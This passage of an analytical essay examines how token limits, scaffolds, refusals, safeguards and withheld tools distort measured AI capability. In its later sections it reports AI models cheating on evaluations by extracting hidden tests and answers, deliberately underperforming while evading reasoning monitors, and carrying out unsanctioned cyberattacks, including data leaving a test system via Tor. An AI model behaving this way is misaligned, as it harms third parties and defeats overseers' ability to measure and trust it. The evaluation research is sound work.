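| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench gained nearly as much as FrontierMath. It looks almost as unresponsive as HealthBench in the fourth column only because its budget rose so little. The FrontierMath figure is rough, since it comes from 12 tasks and the gains varied a great deal between models.

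The starting point also explains an apparent conflict with AISI's blog post, which reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25% (the post does not specify whether this means percentage points). Most of that improvement must come before the 7.3 million and 16 million tokens at which the table starts. Published SWE-Bench Pro evaluations allow between 50 and 250 turns, equivalent to about 473,000 and 16 million tokens, so which result is relevant depends on the evaluation. The limit probably lowers measured performance a lot at 50 turns but very little at 250.

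### When has a curve levelled off?

McFadyen and colleagues measure flattening by the gain over the last doubling of the budget, rescaled to a tenfold increase:

g = [y(limit) − y(limit/2)] / log₁₀(2)

They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1 percentage point, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models with capture-the-flag data were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models both levelled off, the oldest probably because it could get no further and the newest because it had already completed most of the steps.

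A curve can go flat before it reaches its top. The newer model in the ten-task example solves no additional tasks between 2 million and 10 million tokens. With a limit of 8 million, g would be zero and the model would seem to have levelled off at 50%, although it can reach 90%. g is also very noisy in small samples. With 12 tasks and five attempts at each, one extra success during the last doubling raises g by about 5.5 points.

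In an earlier post, AISI suggested looking for the budget that uses the fewest tokens per success. Tokens per success start high because small budgets produce few successes, then fall, then rise again as larger budgets prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. This is a sensible way to save money, but it can hide ability. If the newer model's five quick successes take 1 million tokens each, this method picks a limit of 1 million, which works out to 2 million tokens per success. At a limit of 50 million, the model uses about 17 million tokens per success but solves four more tasks.

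### What newer models do with more tokens

A higher curve could mean that a model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks with fewer output tokens, or solves them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately as reach (the share of tasks solved in at least two independent attempts), efficiency (the output tokens needed on those tasks) and reliability (the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed).

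Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks analysed. The estimated chance that a model reaches a task of average difficulty rose by 63 percentage points from the oldest model to the newest on FrontierMath, but by only 3.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, most on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest.

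The efficiency figures leave out unsuccessful attempts, and dropping this censored data biases them. An older model that succeeds only when a task takes little compute will look efficient. When McFadyen and colleagues compared only the tasks that every model could reach, the improvement held on the same four benchmarks.

How an evaluator divides a token budget also affects results. Splitting it evenly across ten attempts gives a model more chances but stops each attempt sooner. At the full limit, this split raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, counting a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. On FrontierMath it barely helped on average, and three of the newer models did worse. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The systems' solutions kept improving across that range, but by the largest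 budgets a continued run no longer improved faster than a series of fresh attempts.

### Success with an answer key

Some of these gains depend on the oracle's feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. The feedback had no statistically significant effect on the other three benchmarks in the main experiment.

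Someone who asks a model an exam question usually can't tell it whether its answer is right, so the oracle score overstates how well the model will do for that person. The no-feedback score also overstates this, because of the generous scoring rule described earlier. The oracle is more realistic for a programmer with a good set of tests, or for an intruder who can see whether a break-in worked. All of the study's cybersecurity runs used the oracle.

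### A trend that depends on the limit

AISI estimated time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks, requiring a success rate of 80% instead of METR's 50%. For frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI's own relationship between tokens and human time implies that a budget 20 times larger should have extended the horizon at least 20-fold if tokens had been the only obstacle. The horizon grew about sevenfold, so something else also limited the models.

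Among models released over the previous year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. A trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling time of 2.9 months, or about 17-fold growth in a year instead of 6-fold. This is only an illustration, because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period. Leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the choice of token limit seems to matter more than the choice of models.

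The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. METR quotes AISI's explanation that, without the 2.5 million limit, models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. The 14-hour estimate therefore presumably rests on few failures and depends heavily on the statistical model AISI fitted.

It is also unclear whether the same thing happens outside cybersecurity. MIRI found that the largest useful budget has grown over time but that the gain per token shows no consistent trend. McFadyen and colleagues' data show newer models gaining more from each tenfold increase in budget on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but show little or no such pattern on the other three benchmarks they compared. The studies' different mixes of benchmarks could explain much of the disagreement.

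### Choosing a single number

People who have a whole curve often want a single number from it, and METR has reviewed the options. The score at one level of spending is enough if scores level off at a low cost. A low spending limit can also help distinguish strong models that would all score close to 100% with more money. Another option is the score at the plateau, but some curves have no plateau.

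Another way to compare models is to fix a score and compare the token limits they need to achieve it. To solve five of the ten tasks in the earlier example, the older model needs a limit of 20 million tokens and the newer one needs under 2 million. This comparison describes progress well if new models do what old ones did with proportionally fewer tokens. It fails for a score of nine tasks, which the older model cannot achieve at any token limit. The improvements in reach suggest that such cases are common.

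METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a human with the same money. If an agent beats a person at every budget up to $3,000 and loses at every larger one, its expenditure horizon is $3,000. The measure suits tasks on which the agent and the human both keep improving as they spend more. It has no finite value if the agent always wins, and it is unstable if their curves of performance against spending are nearly parallel.

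METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder reports that some models reached horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 of total human effort. METR tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so newer ones may do better. An expenditure horizon can also be censored, because a test that ends while the agent is still ahead gives only a lower bound.

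## Scaffolds that reveal ability and scaffolds that add it

A token limit caps how much work a model can do on a task, and the scaffold organises that work. Like tools, a better scaffold can raise a score by removing an obstacle or by doing part of the task itself.

### One task in three scaffolds

Suppose an agent is given a spreadsheet of bridges and asked how many years after the oldest one opened its replacement opened. The answer must be only a number, and the spreadsheet has no information about replacements. The three scaffolds described here come from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, an experiment by the independent researcher Jason Starace. In each scaffold, a single model does all the reasoning.

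The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model writes its next action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and decides again. Here it might open the file, find that the oldest bridge opened in 1871, search the web, read that work on the new bridge began in 1926, and submit 55. But the new bridge opened in 1929, so the right answer is 58. Nothing in the loop prompts the model to check its answer, though it may do so anyway.

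In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a plan without using any tools. The plan might be to sort the bridges by opening year, look up the replacement, find the year it *opened* and answer with a number only. The software then puts the plan in a fresh prompt, and the model carries it out with tools. This may prevent the mistake, because the model considered the wording of the question before it saw any misleading dates. However, the scaffold has no step for revising a bad plan.

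A planner-actor-rater scaffold has such a step. The planner writes a short list of next steps, the actor carries them out and submits 55, and the rater reviews it. If the rater detects the wrong date, it rejects the answer with a short reason, the planner revises the list and the actor tries again. The rater is the same model under different instructions and has no answer key, so it may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

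### Five models on GAIA

Starace compared these scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Five models attempted 139 questions (53 from the easiest level and 86 from the next) three times in each scaffold. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 86 harder questions. Each gap is the best scaffold's score minus the worst's.

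| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Gap | Gap without faulty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap was 23 points for Haiku and between 4 and 13 for the others.

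The last column is there because of a software fault. When a model failed to fetch a web page, Anthropic's interface sometimes returned an error code that Anthropic's published library could not read, and the run ended. This affected only Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. On the harder questions, the fault ended 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater runs and 53 of its planner-executor runs, but none of its ReAct runs. Opus's gap is 14 points if the lost runs count as failures and 28 if they are left out.

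Neither figure is clearly right. Someone using the scaffold while the fault lasted would have seen the 14-point gap. The 28-point gap assumes that the lost runs would have succeeded as often as the others, which is doubtful. The fault occurred after the software had cleared earlier web addresses from the model's context, so the lost runs were probably long ones on hard questions. If all 43 lost runs had succeeded, the gap between ReAct and planner-actor-rater would have been 31 points, so without the fault it would have been between 14 and 31.

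A bigger problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct measures the combined effect of the loop and the tools. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, and Opus's scores with them differ by only 4 points, or 1 point without the faulty runs. Both differences are within statistical noise. Much of the 28-point gap may therefore come from the tools.

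This also matters for Starace's preregistered prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. Without the faulty runs, the gaps on the easier questions were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. On the harder questions they were 26, 22 and 28, and Starace rejected the prediction. But the gaps between the two scaffolds with identical tools were 26, 3.5 and 1.3 points on those same questions, which fits the prediction well. Three models from one company aren't enough to settle the question, but the evidence for rejecting the prediction looks weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

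Starace also ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, because the cost of reasoning had varied unpredictably in pilot runs. A separate planning step probably helps more when a model can't first plan at length on its own, so the gaps may be larger than most users would see. GAIA's validation questions and answers are public, and some models may have memorised them.

Even with these flaws, the experiment shows that an evaluator can spend more per correct answer and still measure lower accuracy. On the harder questions, Gemini with the planner-executor scaffold got 86% right at $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet with the planner-actor-rater scaffold got 62% right at $1.20, though the fault raised that cost somewhat.

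### Why one correction won't convert the scores

If each scaffold raised or lowered every model's score by a fixed amount, an analyst could convert scores from one scaffold to another by adding a constant. In symbols, the expected score of model m in scaffold s is

Y(m, s) = μ + α(m) + β(s) + γ(m, s)

where μ is the overall average, α(m) is how far the model is above or below it, and β(s) is the scaffold's average effect. The last term, γ(m, s), is the interaction, meaning whatever is peculiar to that model in that scaffold. A single correction works only if γ is zero or small.

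In the GAIA table, the effect of changing scaffolds differs substantially between models. Switching from ReAct to the planner-executor scaffold raised scores by 6 points on average. Adding 6 points to Haiku's ReAct score predicts about 37%, but Haiku scored 22.5%. The same correction predicts about 75% for Gemini, which scored 86%.

Changing the scale doesn't solve this. Starace tested for an interaction on the logit scale and found one (p < 0.0001). In the comparison with identical tools, Haiku scored 20 points higher with the planner-actor-rater scaffold than with the planner-executor, while Gemini scored 11 points lower, and both differences are larger than chance would readily explain. Because the effects have opposite signs, no rescaling that keeps scores in the same order can make them equal. Each model could have its own correction, but finding it would require running the model in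 both scaffolds, which would make the conversion unnecessary.

Model rankings change less between scaffolds than scores do. GPT-5.5, Gemini, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku finish in that order in the first two scaffolds, and the third only swaps the top two. However, excluding the faulty runs moves Opus from third to first in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), a larger study cited by Starace, found a similar pattern across 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. When the scaffold changed, predictions of absolute scores got worse but the rank order stayed stable. Results from another scaffold may therefore be useful for choosing between models, but probably not for judging whether a model has passed a fixed danger threshold.

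The size of the effect also depends on what the benchmark measures. According to Starace's review of earlier work, Pimpale and colleagues' *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. The review also describes Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested six frontier models in four deployment configurations and found that scaffolds had only small effects on measured safety once the evaluation format was held constant. Scaffolds may matter less on a safety benchmark than on a software task because a model can often refuse a request without searching for files or running tests.

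*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the GAIA result. The researchers ran three models in two scaffolds more than 25,000 times on scientific tasks from eight domains. Their statistical model attributed 41.4% of the explained variation in success to the models' reasoning ability and only 1.5% to the scaffold.

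The two studies disagree less than they appear to. The share of variance a factor explains depends on how different the things being compared are, and Ríos-García and colleagues compared two fairly similar scaffolds across models as far apart as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scaffold's share is also small in Starace's table, where differences between models account for about 89% of the variation among the fifteen scores, the scaffold's average effect for 4%, and the interaction between model and scaffold (together with noise) for 7%. The scaffold can move one model's score by 20 points and still explain little of the total variation, because Haiku and GPT-5.5 are so far apart to begin with.

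### What the harness remembers on ARC-AGI-3

At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter, so changing the harness alone raised its score by about 36 points.

ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning settings in each harness, and the effect of reasoning effort also depended on the harness. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. Oddly, switching reasoning off gave 35.2%, about twice the score at the low setting. In the Provider Adapter, all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%. An evaluator who used only the adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly matters, but scores so close to 100% leave little room for an effect to show.

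OpenAI's earlier tests of GPT-5.6 Sol help explain why memory matters so much. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. This is the tripling in OpenAI's title. The 7.8% that others quote must come from a different set of games.

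OpenAI was testing its own model and recommends its own product settings, so it had an interest in the result. But these two changes clearly reveal ability rather than add it, because they give the model no information about the games beyond what it has already seen or worked out.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.2% for that Anthropic model. Sol's 38.3% is higher, but it comes from a different harness and apparently from different games. To find out which model is better at this benchmark when each has suitable memory, someone would have to run Opus 5 with comparable settings on the same games.

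ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For one maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize counts these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

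That makes sense for a comparison with people, but it seems too cautious for judging Astra's ability, because Astra wrote the programs itself. The interpreter ran them quickly and exactly, but the understanding of the game came from the model. If a person had written the maze solver and put it in the harness, the same score would be much weaker evidence of Astra's ability.

### When the scaffold does the work

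A scaffold can also add an ability that the model lacks in a single call, even if the scaffold contains no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a model can only answer whether there is a direct flight from one city to another. A simple program can use it to find out whether any route leads from Lisbon to Osaka. The program asks the model about flights from Lisbon, lists the cities that can be reached, and repeats this for each city on the list, skipping any it has already checked. If Osaka appears on the list, a route exists. The model only looks up single flights, but the program uses its answers to search the whole network.

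Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that certain models can't carry out this kind of search internally. The proof covers models with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. It allows them to write out reasoning before they answer, but the length of that reasoning can grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the number of cities adds a fixed number of steps.

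Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, these models can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by constant-depth circuits whose gates can take majority votes. Deciding whether a route exists is one of the hardest problems in another class, NL, the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. If NL is not contained in TC⁰, no model of this kind can answer the route question correctly for every possible network. Most complexity theorists believe that NL is not contained in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

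Gai and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They ran a model in a harness, recorded the combined system's behavior, and trained a second model of the same size on the recordings. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B reached 43.6% in a harness that called it 85 times, while the trained model levelled off near 36% in a single pass. Training a larger model, with 4 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion, closed the gap.

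The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't apply to models that may reason at much greater length, so it doesn't show that today's strongest models need a scaffold to search. In a separate experiment on arithmetic, a model trained to write out enough steps matched and then overtook one that used a search harness. A model that can write long notes may therefore be able to run the search itself, and one with an interpreter could write the search program. A scaffold that adds only computation, and no knowledge, may still leave the model to supply all the ideas.

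*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied scaffolds whose knowledge clearly comes from outside the model being tested. Strong models built scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on four benchmarks about what the characters in a story believe or want. Each builder received 195 questions with their answers and could write any prompts or code. The researchers then ran each finished scaffold on a test set of 3,900 questions. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 48.8% with a plain prompt and 76.3% across 57 scaffolds. The best run reached 91.2%, compared with 61.9% for the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold.

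Some of that gain probably comes from ability that the plain prompt had hidden. For instance, all 57 scaffolds included code to make sure the software could read the model's answer. But 31 of them also contained programs that solved some questions by fixed rules. One benchmark, BigToM, depends largely on whether a character saw something change, and scaffolds built by GPT-5.5 scored 100% on it. To the extent that code answers the questions, replacing GPT-5.4-mini with a much worse model would not change the score.

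The study's results roughly separate the two effects, because GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the builders. It averaged 68.1% with its own scaffolds, a gain of 19 points, and 87.5% with scaffolds built by GPT-5.5, a gain of 39. So GPT-5.4-mini could get about half of the larger gain without help from a stronger model, and the other half depended on the builder. Even the first half wasn't purely the model's own, because it had the 195 answers and a coding environment.

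A scaffold that performs much of the task also makes models' scores more similar. Qian and colleagues had five builders write scaffolds for a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, as well. Its average score rose 11 points, from 76.1% to 87.1%, while GPT-5.4-mini gained 26 points from the same builders' scaffolds, so the gap between the two models shrank from 27 points to 12. On two of the benchmarks, the scaffolds made Gemini slightly worse, perhaps because the builders' rules replaced judgements it had been getting right.

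Another measure of a scaffold's contribution is how much of the solution it must supply before the model succeeds. Ríos-García and colleagues inserted steps from earlier successful runs into a model's history before it started. When the task was to build a machine-learning model that predicts properties, one or two steps were enough to beat the usual success rate, so the model being tested seems to have needed only a start. When the task was to identify a molecule from its spectra, scores rose only after the model had received nearly the whole solution, so the inserted steps supplied most of the answer.

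### Rating the system or the model

The main argument for rating the system is that people use systems. A company that buys an agent to handle its invoices doesn't care whether the model or the surrounding code catches a duplicate. The argument also applies to misuse assessments, since an attacker can use any freely available scaffold. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning tests them under conditions they were not trained for.

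The argument for rating the model alone is that a scaffold's contribution often doesn't carry over to other tasks. The rules that solve BigToM don't help with tax returns, and anyone who takes the 100% as a sign of general social understanding will be badly wrong. Scores from a plain scaffold are also easier to compare across companies. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the rest, so part of any difference between the models could reflect the engineers' work.

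But nobody can run an agent without a scaffold, so in practice "the model alone" means the model in a simple scaffold that someone chose. ARC Prize's Standard harness is simple and the same for every company, but it poorly measured what Astra could do with a working memory. ARC Prize now publishes labelled results from both harnesses, which seems better than choosing one. If a scaffold contains more than memory and general tools, readers also need to know who wrote the task-specific parts and whether they had seen the answers to similar questions.

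Neither rating covers scaffolds that don't exist yet. Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can build a new scaffold around it. GPT-5.4-mini gained 39 points on average when GPT-5.5 built the scaffold. An assessment made on the day of release can therefore go out of date even though the model hasn't changed.

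## Safeguards, access limits and rules on permitted moves

Developers and evaluators also limit models deliberately. A filter or a trained refusal may block an answer. A developer may withhold a tool or permission that a task requires, such as internet access. Outside researchers may have no way to test the newest model. An evaluator may mark a successful attempt as a failure because it broke the rules of the test. The model itself may also underperform on purpose. All of these can lower a score without changing the model's ability, but they look different in an evaluator's records, and some are much easier to correct for than others.

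### Forty refusals

Suppose a model is given 100 tasks. It refuses 40 of them and solves 45 of the other 60. It scores 45% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the evaluator looks only at attempted tasks. To find out how many of the 100 tasks it could solve if it tried them all, let q be the share of the refused tasks that it would solve. The answer is then

(45 + 40q) / 100

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the true share lies between 45% and 85%. The width of this range equals the refusal rate, so running more tasks of the same kind won't narrow it. To narrow it, the evaluator needs either an assumption about q or a version of the model that refuses less.

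An evaluator who reports 75% assumes that q is 0.75, meaning that the model could solve refused tasks at the same rate as attempted ones. That would be reasonable if the model refused at random, but it refuses because of what a task asks for. If it reviews code but refuses to write attacks, which are harder, it might be able to solve only 10 of the 40 refused tasks, and the true figure would be 55%. If it instead refuses textbook exercises that contain alarming words, it might be able to solve 38. The true figure would then be 83%, even though the evaluator would see the same data as in the first case.

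Refusals can also distort a trend if they act as a tighter constraint on newer models, the case described earlier. OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. Suppose an older model could solve 60% of a set of tasks and refuses 10% of them at random, while a newer one could solve 80% and refuses 40% at random. If refusals count as failures, the older model scores 54% and the newer one 48%. The score falls by 6 points even though ability has risen by 20.

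### Astra with and without its safeguards

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a public version that helps with work such as code review and patching but refuses more advanced requests. Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners get the most advanced cyber capabilities.

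AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (the filters that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Because nobody had asked for these attacks, their frequency depends on propensity as well as ability. They still show that Astra can carry out such attacks, at least in a simulation.

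Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to measuring ability alone, because the model had explicit instructions to break into current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges to Sol's 14%, and on 30% of the medium ones to Sol's 15%. If any of OpenAI's filters were running, these figures could still be too low.

Testing the public version of Astra with every safeguard on shows what an ordinary user could do with it today. Evaluators need results from a version without safeguards to find out what would happen if someone got past them or stole the model, or if OpenAI relaxed its rules. Those results measure the model's latent capability.

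However, an estimate of present risk has to cover every setting in which a model runs, including its developer's own tests, not just the public product. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had its production safeguards off as part of the test and believes they would have prevented the attack. If so, an accurate evaluation of the safeguarded product could still have missed the risk to Hugging Face.

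A refusal rate measured on single requests can make a model look much safer than it is, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be about 63%. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker tries repeatedly to get harmful help, and the model passes only if it gives none in any of the attempts. OpenAI found that Astra resisted these attackers better than OpenAI's earlier models did. But in February 2026, AISI described an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards on many different requests, and the method worked on the best-defended systems.

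OpenAI also trains its models to refuse, and that training remains when the classifiers are switched off. Since OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, a test with only the classifiers off may still underestimate its ability. METR received both a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the final version, presumably to reduce this problem.

### A missing tool looks like a missing skill

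A refusal is usually easy to recognise, but when an evaluator withholds a tool, the model may try the task and fail. If the evaluator had disconnected the internet in the example of 100 tasks, some of the 15 failures might be due to the lack of access, but the scores would not show how many.

There is little good evidence on the size of this effect. To illustrate how several limits might combine on SWE-bench Verified, Gringras and Salahshoor assume that a model without tools keeps about 69% of its score. That figure comes from comparing different companies' models in similar scaffolds, not from removing one model's tools. Gringras and Salahshoor also found that only 5.6% of full-text papers on models that can use tools disclosed whether the models had access to tools.

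AISI gives models access to the open internet in its cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it. This makes the tests more realistic but also more dangerous. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it has since changed its security arrangements. Such changes are necessary, but if evaluators restrict internet access as a result, later models will be tested under tighter conditions than earlier ones, and anyone comparing their scores will need to know this.

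### Successes that break the rules

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The three estimates of Sol's time horizon given earlier, which METR published in June 2026, correspond to three ways of treating the 40 refusals.

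| Treatment | Refusal example | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 45% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 75% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 85% | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of the three estimates robust. The middle one is so uncertain because excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for a model this strong. The highest is well outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

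The choice also affects Sol's rank. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes. If it counts as success, Sol is far ahead of Opus 4.6.

When a model cheats, the run doesn't show whether it could have done the task properly, just as a refusal doesn't. A model that copies hidden source code may or may not have been able to write it. An employer who wants the program written can reasonably count the run as a failure. But the run also shows that the model can find and exploit a flaw, which may matter more than the original task to someone assessing cyber risk. Counting the run as a success still gives the wrong time horizon, because finding the answer to a 20-hour task in a few minutes doesn't show that the model can do 20 hours of work.

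The distinction is harder to draw in cyber tests, because breaking into systems is often the task. AISI reported in July 2026 finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR adds that scaffold prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats. Two evaluators could therefore get different horizons for the same model even if they used the same tasks and scored cheating the same way.

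METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems a sensible use of the available evidence, but it is weaker than a direct measurement because the scores came from the developer and a trend is a poor way to detect a model that departs from it.

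### Failing on purpose

If a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the result looks like an ordinary failure. In the example, the model might have been able to solve some or all of the 15 tasks it failed, so the upper bound rises from 85% to 100%. The lower bound of 45% still holds as long as the 45 successes are genuine.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught by monitors that read its written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found that it could, and that it had more control than Sol over what appeared in its reasoning. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted.

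A drop in visible misbehaviour is hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported related incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR says it could become more concerned, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected sandbagging is also hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows how often the detection method works, so researchers test such methods on models with a known hidden skill.

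### When outsiders test weaker models

The academic literature often describes models that are well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI fits to results from many benchmarks. For each paper, the gap is

ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model tested

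*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites Gringras and Salahshoor's audit as covering 4,766 papers, with a median gap of 10.85 points. The audit's current results section gives 10.45 points, based on 12,668 papers. The 4,766 papers are the ones whose full text the auditors could retrieve. A gap of 10.45 points is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grows by about 4 points with each year of publication.

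Readers may apply the papers' results too widely. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. They didn't rerun any of the experiments, so their work doesn't show that the papers are wrong about the models they tested, or that a newer model would have done better on the same tasks.

Two explanations for the gap are that papers take a long time to appear and that researchers can't get or afford the best models. Gringras and Salahshoor don't estimate how much each contributes, but their data give some clues.

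The formula compares models on the day of the test, but only 18.4% of the full-text papers give that date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Publication delay affects the gap only through this assumption. The median gap is 14.84 points with an assumed delay of zero and 3.83 with a delay of a year, because the best public model was weaker a year earlier.

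Among the 746 papers that give a test date and have the necessary scores, the median gap is only 3.52 points. Most papers may take much longer than 180 days to appear, which would make the headline figure too high. Alternatively, researchers who record their test dates may also tend to use newer models. The papers with dates are not a random sample, since 28% of medical papers give one, compared with only 5% of coding papers. The 3.52-point median therefore can't be assumed to hold for the whole literature, just as the 75% figure can't be assumed to hold for the refused tasks.

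Delay matters to someone reading a paper on the day it comes out, however well the researchers chose their model. The 14.84-point figure is a rough estimate of how far behind the tested model is by then. It is about 4 points more than the headline gap, though Gringras and Salahshoor warn against treating such differences as the effect of peer review.

Cost is probably part of the explanation too. A leading model set to reason at length can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same developer. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat the analysis using only models that researchers could reasonably afford, but they lacked the historical prices.

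Among 4,014 papers that tested one model when a stronger one from the same family was already available, the median gap between the two models was 12.63 points. If the estimated test dates are right, publication delay can't explain why the weaker model was tested, so the reason was presumably cost, limited access or habit. But the median is sensitive to the release date used for GPT-4. Moving that date by one day excludes the 2,588 papers in which the two models are GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and reduces the median to 8.54.

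The audit also can't measure the strictest access limits, because it compares each paper with the best public model. If a university team tested the public version of Astra on the day it was released, its paper could show a gap of zero, but the team would still learn little about the cyber abilities that OpenAI reserves for a few partners.

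## Estimating capability from proxies

Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how far academic papers lag behind. The index is itself an estimate, which Epoch infers from benchmark scores. Other researchers estimate capability from a model's training compute or from the best scores that comparable models have reached. An omitted constraint can distort each of these proxies in a different way.

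### From many scores to one number

Epoch's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, both on the same scale, and predicts the model's score as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

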